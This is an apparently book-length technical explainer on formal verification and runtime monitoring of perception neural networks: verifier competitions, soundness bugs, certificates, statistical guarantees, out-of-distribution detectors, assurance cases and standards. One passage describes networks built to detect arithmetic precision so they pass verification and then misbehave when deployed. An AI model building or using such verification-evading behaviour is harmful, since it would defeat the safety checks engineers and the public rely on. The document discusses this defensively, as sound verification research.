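Smaller tiles give tighter bounds, but they don't always increase the running time. Yang and Rinard tried widths from 0.05 to 0.8, and the total time was lowest at around 0.2. The time rises below that width because there are more tiles, and above it because many more ReLUs can have either sign within each tile, so every optimisation takes longer.

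### The cost of another variable

If the height of the camera also varied and needed 1,000 steps, there would be 960 million tiles, and the same 40 processors would need about 15,000 hours, or 20 months. The tiles are independent, so 4,000 processors could finish in 150 hours. But if a fourth variable also needed 1,000 steps, those 4,000 processors would need 17 years.

Some variables may need fewer steps. Covering camera heights from 20 to 24 units, enough for the van in the earlier example, would take forty steps of 0.1 units and about 600 hours. All these estimates assume that each optimisation stays as easy as before, but in practice the boxes would be larger, because each pixel's range would also have to allow for the change in height.

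A faster verifier reduces the time per tile, but each new variable multiplies the number of tiles. Curves, shadows, worn paint and other cars would add dozens of variables. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well for other problems with few state variables and a sensor that engineers can model precisely. Runways and factory floors fit that description much better than city streets do.

### What current tools can prove

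The yearly verification competition best shows what the tools can do. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 benchmarks included networks with up to 138 million parameters and between 1 and 1.2 million input values. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples on the main set of benchmarks.

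α,β-CROWN won again in the July 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues. It settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main set, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The totals for the two years are not directly comparable, because the organisers changed the benchmarks. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems without a recorded wrong answer. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

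The winner's results in 2026 varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proofs | Counter­examples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Distance estimated from a generated image | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small camera movements in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
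| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table was not difficult, partly because some of its problems change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but 77 of their problems remained undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, so the benchmark's designers shrank these networks to two or three layers. As a result, the networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary test images correctly. A developer would be unlikely to use such a network in a vehicle, and a proof about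 it does not apply to a larger one.

No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems on Postovan and Erașcu's road-sign networks, even though the smallest change allowed was a single brightness level. The distance benchmark comes closest to a proof of correctness like Yang and Rinard's, but the verifier mostly found faults there.

Proofs are generally harder to find than counterexamples. One entrant in 2026, SuperSimple, deliberately used only a standard attack and linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

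Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this lowers its accuracy somewhat. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained in this way. One classifies 83.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stays correct on 66.0% of the photographs when every pixel value may change by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each problem, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided.

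### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. In 2025, three of the seven tools gave answers that the organisers counted as wrong, 62 in all. In 2026, eight of 13 did. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, had 94 wrong answers that year, and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. False proofs are much more dangerous than invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time.

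False proofs are also harder to detect, because they only come to light if somebody finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks. However, the benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly every problem for which an attack found a counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result on the transformers needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

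Some benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. One turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench, and their tool's only wrong answer in 2026 was on that benchmark.

Developers can also run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug. ACT includes such a check but still gave its ten wrong answers, so passing the check does not guarantee that a verifier is correct.

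Mistakes in the query can also make a proof misleading. If an engineer accidentally sets a pixel's lower limit above its upper limit, no input satisfies the conditions, so the verifier correctly reports that no counterexample exists, but the proof covers no inputs. The engineer can catch this mistake in seconds by checking that a few real images satisfy the input conditions.

### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

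*(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.*

Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units, so the order of additions can differ from one machine to another.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, deceived verifiers with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network can pass verification and then misbehave on the vehicle's computer. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they show that this only bounds the output under exact arithmetic, which may differ from the output the deployed network computes. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output takes much more computation.

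These networks were malicious by design. When developers train a network themselves, rounding usually changes its output very slightly, and they can allow for this by proving a somewhat stricter tolerance than the vehicle needs. A carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust has more reason to worry.

Rounding can also change the verdict when a result is very close to the limit. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in 2025 that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth, and the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 62 to 495. Many of the disputed proofs may have been correct, since a tolerance changes the problem and a proof and a counterexample can then both be right.

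The organisers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore earn full points for opposite answers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is rounded, so the rule makes the scoring reproducible but cannot show which answer is right.

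Engineers can instead verify the code that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, for testing tools that attempt this. The correct answer is known for each program, so the collection can also expose unsound tools.

### When the deployed network is different

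A proof applies to the network that the verifier read. Before installing a network in a vehicle, developers often compress it, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. This changes every layer slightly, so the proof no longer applies directly.

The proof can still be useful if the engineers bound the difference between the two networks. Suppose they have proved that the original's offset error is at most 2.65 units for some set of positions, and that the compressed network's output never differs from the original's by more than 0.3 units on the same images. The compressed network's error is then at most 2.95 units. A verifier can also try to prove the 0.3-unit bound, because a VNN-LIB 2.0 query can include both networks. Comparing the two networks on test images would show only a typical difference.

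Some of the simplifications in the competition are too large for this approach. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one, and the vision transformers use a non-standard normalisation step. The modified networks are good test problems for verifiers, but anyone who wants a guarantee for the original networks would have to verify them from scratch.

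The software around the network also needs to be checked. If the vehicle's program crops the camera image differently than the proof assumes, or scales brightness to a range of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the network receives inputs that the proof does not cover.

### Proofs that another program can check

Engineers can reduce their reliance on a complicated verifier by having it write down its reasoning for a much simpler program to check. The earlier claim that ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) is at most 2.1 shows what such a certificate contains. Write r for ReLU(x − 1). In the case where x + 1 is at least 0, a counterexample would have to satisfy

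*y = x + 1 − r, r ≥ x − 1 and y > 2.1.*

Adding the two inequalities gives r + y > x + 1.1, but the equation requires r + y = x + 1, so no such counterexample can exist. In the other case, y is at most 0, which contradicts y > 2.1.

If a set of linear constraints has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that the verifier can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. Finding those numbers may take a long search, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition. The complete certificate lists every split and the numbers for every final case. The checker confirms each contradiction and that the splits leave no case out.

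Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a certified checker of this kind for Marabou, an established verifier, so that users can trust Marabou's proofs without trusting all of its code. They also hope the checker will help people use network verifiers within proof assistants, which are programs for building mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

Bringing the network itself into a proof assistant is difficult. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing the network out in the assistant can crash it, because even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. The assistant would also need a definition of each type of operation the network uses, and PyTorch, a common library for building networks, has more than 3,500 types.

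The competition does not yet require proof certificates, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal. For the road network, a fully checkable result would need certificates for all 3.84 million optimisations and a separate argument that each box contains every image from its tile. A certificate can rule out a bug in the verifier's reasoning, but it cannot show that the input set is right or that the deployed network computes the same function as the verified one.

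### Guarantees from sampling

When a network is too large for a proof, engineers can use a statistical guarantee instead. Conformal prediction is a popular method because it makes no assumptions about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. It needs only a set of examples with known errors.

Suppose engineers run the road network on 999 randomly chosen images and sort the offset errors from smallest to largest. The error on the next image from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 990/1,000, or 99%, chance of being no larger than the 990th error on the list. If the 990th error is 2 units, the engineers can give 2 units as a limit with 99% coverage.

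The 99% is an average over all the sets of 999 images that the engineers might have drawn. For the set they drew, the true coverage will usually be between 98.3% and 99.5%. More images would narrow this range.

The guarantee also holds only if the next image is drawn independently from the same source as the others, so it does not cover consecutive video frames or images from a new country or season.

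Two tools in the competition, NNV and its successor n2v, use conformal prediction. They sample points from the input set, run the network on them and compute a region that should contain the output for another sampled point with a chosen probability. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs than its exact methods, but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

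In this case the probability refers to how the engineer samples the set, which may have little to do with how inputs arise in use. Suppose a network adds up 3,072 pixel values, and each value may change by up to ε, up or down. If the changes are independent and every value in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation of the total is 32ε. A conformal limit with 99% coverage would then be about 74ε above the original total. But an attacker who raises every pixel by ε increases the total by 3,072ε, about 41 times as much. The conformal limit is therefore reasonable for random sensor noise, but it doesn't bound the change an attacker can cause.

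The tool SobolBox samples a network's outputs in search of the most extreme ones, and reports a property as proved if all the outputs it finds are acceptable. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. In the 2025 competition, the organisers credited SobolBox with proving 1,122 properties, but 382 of these results counted as wrong once the organisers accepted counterexamples within a millionth of the limit. The competition has no separate category for probabilistic answers, so readers of its tables have to know how each tool works to tell which results are proofs.

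Engineers can also combine a proof with sampling. Suppose a verifier settles 950,000 of the road network's tiles and runs out of time on the other 10,000. If the engineers draw 300 random camera positions from the undecided tiles and find no error above the tolerance, they can use the 3/n rule to state with 95% confidence that the network's error exceeds the tolerance in at most 1% of the positions in those tiles. They would have to report this result separately from the proof and list the undecided tiles, so that the vehicle's designers can keep it out of those positions or handle them another way.

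## Checking inputs in operation and judging the finished case

A proof covers only a specified set of inputs, so a vehicle can rely on it only while its camera records images in that set. Ideally, a program in the vehicle would check whether each new image is feasible, meaning that some covered state of the world could have produced it. Yang and Rinard knew of no tractable way to do this, even for their simulated road. Computing the image for a given camera position is easy, but testing feasibility means searching a continuous range of positions for one that produces exactly that image.

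### What membership in a verified box guarantees

Testing whether an image lies in one of the boxes that the verifier covered is much easier. The proof for the road network used 960,000 boxes, each containing every image from one small tile of camera positions. A program can compare each pixel with a box's limits, and the network's own estimate narrows the search to about 36,000 boxes. This is because the proof limits the error to 12.66 units and 7.13°, so any box that contains the image must belong to a tile within those distances of the estimate.

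Suppose the program finds the new image in the box from the earlier example, where the true offsets range from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's outputs from 9.8 to 10.4. The box then also contains a feasible image on which the network is off by at most 0.4 units, and the network's outputs for the two images differ by at most 0.6 units. If the new image is not itself feasible, Yang and Rinard guarantee nothing more, and its true offset could be anything.

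If the image is feasible, the network's error on it is at most the largest error bound among the boxes that contain it. The program has to take the largest because the camera could be in any of the corresponding tiles. This bound is often much tighter than the overall bound of 12.66 units, and a controller could use it to decide how much to trust each estimate.

An image from the van with the raised camera can pass the test and still produce a wrong answer. On a wider road, the van's image at an offset of 36 can be identical to the original camera's image at 30, as calculated earlier. That image lies in a verified box, so the test accepts it. The network returns about 30, which is wrong by about 6 units, or 30 centimetres. No test of the image alone could catch this error, because the pixels are identical, but a map with lane widths or a record of the camera's height could reveal it.

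An image outside every box cannot be feasible, so the proof does not cover it. On a real road, every image with a visible sky would fall outside the boxes, because they fix the sky's brightness at exactly 0. Engineers would have to widen the boxes to allow for real skies and sensor noise, and then repeat the proof.

Developers without a simulator can obtain verified regions from their data. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu group similar inputs that have the same label. A verifier then finds a radius around each group's centre within which the network always returns that label. They suggest checking whether inputs fall inside these "safe regions" during operation, which takes only one distance calculation per region. The network will give any input inside a region that region's label, but the label is guaranteed to be correct only if every input in the region belongs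 to that class.

### Sensor and condition checks

A vehicle can also check the conditions directly, for example with a light sensor or a map of lane widths. These checks cover the operational design domain but not the pixels, so they would miss a smear on the lens.

Comparing consecutive estimates provides another check. If a car cannot move sideways faster than 1 metre per second, its true offset changes by at most 3.3 centimetres, or 0.67 units, between images at 30 images a second. Two consecutive estimates that are each within 2 units of the truth can therefore differ by at most 4.67 units. A larger jump proves that at least one is out of tolerance. The check takes little computation and needs no training, but it cannot detect a constant error like the van's.

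### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors learn from data what familiar inputs look like. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how uncertain the network's output is, or how far the network's internal values are from those that training images produced. Developers often choose a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images through, which makes the false-alarm rate 5%.

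A network may estimate the lane position correctly on its first snowy road, even though a good detector would flag the image as unfamiliar. The detector would also miss the road network's errors if they occurred only in one tiny region of offsets and angles, because images from there would look just like the training images around them.

There are also theoretical limits on what a detector can learn. Fang and co-authors published the first results on these limits in 2022, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) develops them further. Both papers concern whether a learning method, given enough data, can get close to the best possible detector for every problem in some class. The researchers found a condition that any learnable class must meet and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings.

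A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a detector measures one quantity, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for familiar images. Out of 100 images in use, 40 are familiar and 60 are not. The unfamiliar ones might be spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, or between 1 and 2:

| Rule | Mistakes if unfamiliar images lie between 0.5 and 1.5 | Mistakes if they lie between 1 and 2 |
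|---|---|---|
| Alarm above 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Alarm above 1 | 30 | 0 |

The best rule depends on where the unfamiliar images lie. A training set of only familiar images looks the same wherever the unfamiliar ones lie, so collecting more familiar images would not help a developer choose the rule.

Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. The strict definition of learnability requires one amount of training data to be enough for every problem in the class. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, which lets that amount vary with the problem. They also provide learning algorithms for the cases in which learning is possible.

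Success is possible under the weaker definition, but a developer may not know when there is enough data, because the amount needed can depend on facts about the unfamiliar images that nobody knows in advance. The theorems therefore allow for a good detector for one camera on one kind of road, but do not support a general promise that a detector will catch whatever is new. A developer has to name the kinds of unfamiliar image that the detector should catch, such as fog or a dirty lens, and measure how many it misses.

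### Bounds on internal values and inferred preconditions

Some monitors check whether each input meets a proof's assumption. The monitor for the Audi network, for example, compares the values in a late layer with the limits that the proof assumed, which takes 200 comparisons per image for 100 neurons. Unlike a general detector of unfamiliar inputs, it flags exactly the inputs that the proof does not cover. It can still raise many false alarms, up to 0.6 a second at 30 images a second, given the 2% limit calculated earlier for 100 neurons.

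*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a program meant to derive conditions on a network's inputs from the network itself. It starts from a condition on the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to a condition on each input feature. Many inputs to a layer can give the same output, so DeepInfer cannot reverse the layers exactly and uses a least-squares approximation. It then counts how often validation data violate each feature's condition and uses the average count as a threshold. It predicts that the network is wrong about a new input if more features exceed the threshold than stay below it.

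Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has diabetes, from tables of data with 8 to 28 features. For the more accurate networks, DeepInfer had a recall of 0.98 and an F-1 score, which combines recall with precision, of 0.84. An earlier tool, SelfChecker, had 0.59 and 0.52. DeepInfer was also about three times faster and took an average of 0.22 seconds for a whole test set.

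These scores appear to count correct predictions as the positive class. If so, a recall of 0.98 means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the network's correct answers, not that it caught 98% of the wrong ones. Accepting every answer from a network that is right 77% of the time, like the diabetes network in the paper's introduction, would give a recall of 1 and an F-1 score of 0.87. Because of the approximation and the averaged threshold, an input can also satisfy the inferred conditions and still produce a wrong output. DeepInfer is therefore a statistical warning system, although it is described in logical terms, and its results on tabular data are weak evidence of how it would perform on camera images.

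### False alarms and the fallback

A detector of unfamiliar images that checks 30 images a second with a 5% false-alarm rate produces 1.5 false alarms a second, or 5,400 an hour. If unfamiliar images are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them. In 100,000 images, it raises 95 justified alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are justified.

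A vehicle cannot stop for every alarm, so engineers combine alarms over time, for example by requiring five in a row before the vehicle reacts. If false alarms were independent, a run of five would begin at about 1 image in 3.4 million, or once in 31 hours of driving. But consecutive images are similar, so the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. If the 5,400 false alarms came in runs of one second each, the rule would still trigger once every 20 seconds. Engineers therefore have to measure false alarms per hour on continuous recordings, because multiplying the rates for single images can give an answer thousands of times too low.

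Waiting for more alarms also delays the response. If a detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each unfamiliar image, it needs about seven images on average to produce five alarms in a row. Those images take 0.23 seconds, during which a car moving at 14 metres per second travels 3.2 metres. In the braking example, the controller had only 4 metres to spare.

Bensalem and colleagues recommend monitoring the whole system as well as the network, because many perception errors do not change what the vehicle does. The system can ignore these errors and switch to a simpler controller when an alarm is serious. Engineers can also save the scene and use it to improve the network later.

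Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes how Collins Aerospace demonstrated such a switch. A neural network planned how an aircraft should avoid other aircraft, and a conventional planner produced a backup plan. Separate software predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

This arrangement works because the selecting software does not depend on the network for the positions of the aircraft. A lane-keeping car that gets its lane position only from a camera has no such independent information. It could hold its steering for a moment, but at 14 metres per second it drifts 24 centimetres sideways each second for every degree of heading error. With 35 centimetres to spare on each side, a 2° error takes it out of the lane within a second. The fallback therefore needs another source of position,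 such as a second type of sensor, and its own tests. False alarms are also a safety problem, because an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

### Which guarantees are achievable

Bensalem and colleagues consider a deterministic guarantee, one that rules out failures altogether, infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They argue instead for a statistical guarantee of the form

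*P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.*

This means that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of an error in use is at most ε. They do not expect a network alone to achieve a good guarantee, so they propose making the claim about a network and a monitor together. If the network errs on 1% of images and the monitor rejects 90% of those, wrong outputs reach the rest of the vehicle on 0.1% of images. As with a network that may abstain, the claim must also limit how often the monitor rejects an input.

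Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that records values from inside the network for past decisions, groups similar values and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if its values fall in a box of good decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of bad ones. Statistical methods then give one bound on the error rate inside each box and another on how often the monitor misjudges whether an input belongs to any box. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these bounds into one guarantee to future work.

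Just combining the boxes takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 100 good boxes and the engineers want 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% in every one of them. With only 95% confidence per box, several of the 100 bounds could be wrong. A confidence of 99.95% per box is enough, but it raises the requirement from about 300 error-free samples per box to about 760, or 76,000 in total. These samples must be new, because the boxes already fit the data used to build them.

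Research at Collins Aerospace takes a different approach from Bensalem and colleagues, though not in reply to them. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method for bounding a network's error on unseen data by mathematical proof instead of statistics. Yang and Rinard's result is also deterministic, since it rules out larger errors at every covered camera position, but it concerns a simulated road, while Bensalem and colleagues' objection concerns the real environment. The two positions are compatible if the proof covers a stated input set and the evidence that real images belong to that set is statistical. The guarantee for the vehicle is then limited by the weaker of the proof and the evidence.

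### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case sets out why a system is acceptable for a stated use. It has a top-level claim, evidence such as test results and proofs, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a lane-keeping car, the top-level claim might be that errors in the camera's position estimate will not take the car out of its lane in the permitted conditions. The argument could divide it into five smaller claims:

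| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can absorb errors up to a stated limit | Analysis of the steering and the vehicle | A wrong model of tyres or delays |
| The network stays within the limit for every image in the input set | The verifier's result | A bug in the verifier |
| The input set contains the images that the camera records | Measurements with the real camera | Conditions that nobody measured |
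| The car runs the network that the engineers verified | File checksums and a comparison of outputs | Compression or different image processing |
| The car detects other images and responds safely | Tests of the monitor and the fallback | Missed alarms, or a fallback that needs the same camera |

All five are necessary. A flawless proof for the second claim contributes nothing to safety if the third is false.

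Most assurance cases are written in ordinary language, which makes a missing step easy to overlook. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated a short case into logic to check whether its conclusion followed. The case concerns a pedestrian detector whose boxes are sometimes too small. To compensate, a program enlarges every box by the largest factors that any training image required, which in their example are 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. The claim is that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian. The evidence offered is that the enlarged boxes cover the labels on all training images and that these images faithfully represent the conditions of use.

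The proof failed because the evidence showed that the enlarged boxes cover the labels, but the argument lacked the claim that the labels cover the pedestrians. The computer accepted the proof after the researchers added this claim and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. Some assessment methods calculate confidence in a conclusion from confidence in each piece of evidence. Such a method could have given 100% confidence in the original argument, although its conclusion did not follow. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the calculated figure as an upper bound at best.

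A valid proof can still rest on false evidence. To keep the proof simple, the researchers assumed that whatever holds for the training images also holds in use, which they acknowledge is an extremely strong assumption. A statistical version would be more believable. If the factors come from 10,000 independent pedestrians, the chance that the next pedestrian needs a larger factor in width or height is at most 2 in 10,001. The conclusion would then change from "always covers" to "almost always covers".

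The example also shows why a reviewer should ask how a metric relates to safety. Enlarging a perfect box by these factors multiplies its area by 2.28, so its intersection over union with the true box falls from 1 to 0.44. With the 0.5 threshold used for the runway detector, the enlarged box would count as an error. Yet it is safer for a car that never enters a predicted box, though it may cause more unnecessary braking.

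### What the standards and the law require

Several documents describe what such a case should contain. The University of York's guidance on the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows the development of a learned component through the stages of scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of the argument. Verification evidence can include both tests and formal proofs, and the deployment stage covers the assumptions the system must monitor in use.

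UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many topics the case must address but does not set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a technology. After release, developers must also track indicators that could show a claim to be false. For the lane-keeping car, one indicator could be the number of alarms per hour, since a sudden rise might mean the road no longer matches the input set.

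ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and complements the existing standards on hazards caused by faults and hazards that arise without them. It covers data, verification, confidence in development tools, measures during operation and safety requirements for the AI component, and it requires an assurance argument that brings the evidence together. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO normally reviews within three years.

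Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it is less specific about evidence. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans, and have suitable protection against attacks such as adversarial examples. The Act does not set a numerical level or require a formal proof.

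As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies directly to many medical devices. It does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

| Document | Main demand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | An argument and evidence for each stage of developing the learned component | Voluntary guidance, published in 2021 |
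| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle, with independent assessment | Voluntary standard; third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements and an assurance argument for AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification, published in December 2024 and due for review by the end of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In force since August 2024, with later dates for high-risk systems |

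The Act originally set starting dates of August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A reviewer therefore has to check which date applies to the product.

None of these documents settles how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) lists the evidence it considers relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but not how much would be sufficient. In *MLEAP*, a research project for the European aviation regulator, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods for judging whether a data set is complete and representative. They identified more than 15 factors that affect the answer, and no method could isolate even some of them. The methods were useful, but their results remained "fuzzy" and needed careful analysis by experts.

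### Matching formal evidence to objectives

ForMuLA (2023), a joint study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, examined which of EASA's objectives formal methods could help meet. According to EASA's summary, it found that these methods could help show that a model is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour. The study left open which tools a developer should choose.

Cofer explains how the aviation industry distinguishes three related terms. Stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the permitted conditions, and generalisation concerns inputs within those conditions but between the training examples. A proof of what verifiers call local robustness is therefore evidence of stability in the aviation sense. A developer who submitted it as evidence of robustness would leave the boundary of the conditions unexamined.

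The study's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. The team used statistical methods to assess the data and formal methods to check stability, robustness and monotonicity.

To make verification manageable in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked the network's requirements only around the points of the test set, although the requirements apply to all inputs. They combined bounds on the network's outputs, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. The evidence is strong near the test points but does not establish the requirements for all inputs, and the researchers left to future work how well the local results represent the network's behavior elsewhere.

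In its summary, EASA names the limited scalability of the tools as the main challenge. Cofer describes perception as a strength of neural networks but also the hardest application to verify. He proposes starting with two easier cases. For functions whose failure has only minor effects, engineers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For critical functions, they could use simple networks with a few numerical inputs and justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. In his view, complex networks such as those for images could not yet meet all the objectives. Verifiers have improved since 2023, but no later result proves a full-size camera network correct on real roads.

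### Auditing one sentence

A supplier's claim that "the network is 99.8% accurate and formally verified" may be true and still give a buyer little to rely on.

The accuracy figure needs a sample size. Two errors in 1,000 independent images give 99.8% accuracy, but by the calculation used earlier, the test cannot exclude an error rate of 0.63%, about three times the observed rate. If the images are consecutive video frames, the uncertainty is much larger. The two halves may also concern different inputs. The supplier may have measured accuracy on the whole test set and run the verifier on 100 images from it.

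The word "verified" raises further questions:

| Question | A true but weak answer | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | The output barely changes under slight noise | A limit on the error relative to the true position |
| Which inputs? | Boxes around 100 stored images | Every image from stated ranges of position, light and weather |
| What tolerance? | A value chosen after the proof | A value derived from what the vehicle can absorb |
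| Which sensor model? | Stored images with altered brightness | A camera model and its measured difference from the real camera |
| Which tool? | A verifier that reported no counterexample | Its version, the undecided cases and, if possible, proof certificates |
| Which deployed version? | The network before compression | The file in the vehicle, or a proved limit on the difference |
| What happens outside the set? | The network still returns an answer | Measured alarm rates and a tested fallback |

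The answer about the deployed version may no longer hold after a change. EASA's concept paper lists which objectives a developer must address again. If the developer moves an approved network to new hardware, the implementation objectives apply again, but almost none of the training objectives do. If the network is used at another airport, the data collection objectives apply again, along with most of the training and verification objectives. A newer version of the training software makes the training objectives apply again even if the data stay the same. A supplier who retrains the network every month therefore needs a way to repeat the proof each time.

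A checkable claim for Yang and Rinard's network would be: "For every image that the simulated camera can produce at offsets from −40 to 40 units and angles from −60° to 60°, the offset error is at most 12.66 units and the angle error at most 7.13°. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, a camera height of 20 units and a straight road without shadows or other vehicles. It does not cover a real camera, and the system has no monitor or fallback." A reviewer can compare these error limits with the errors the car's controller can tolerate.
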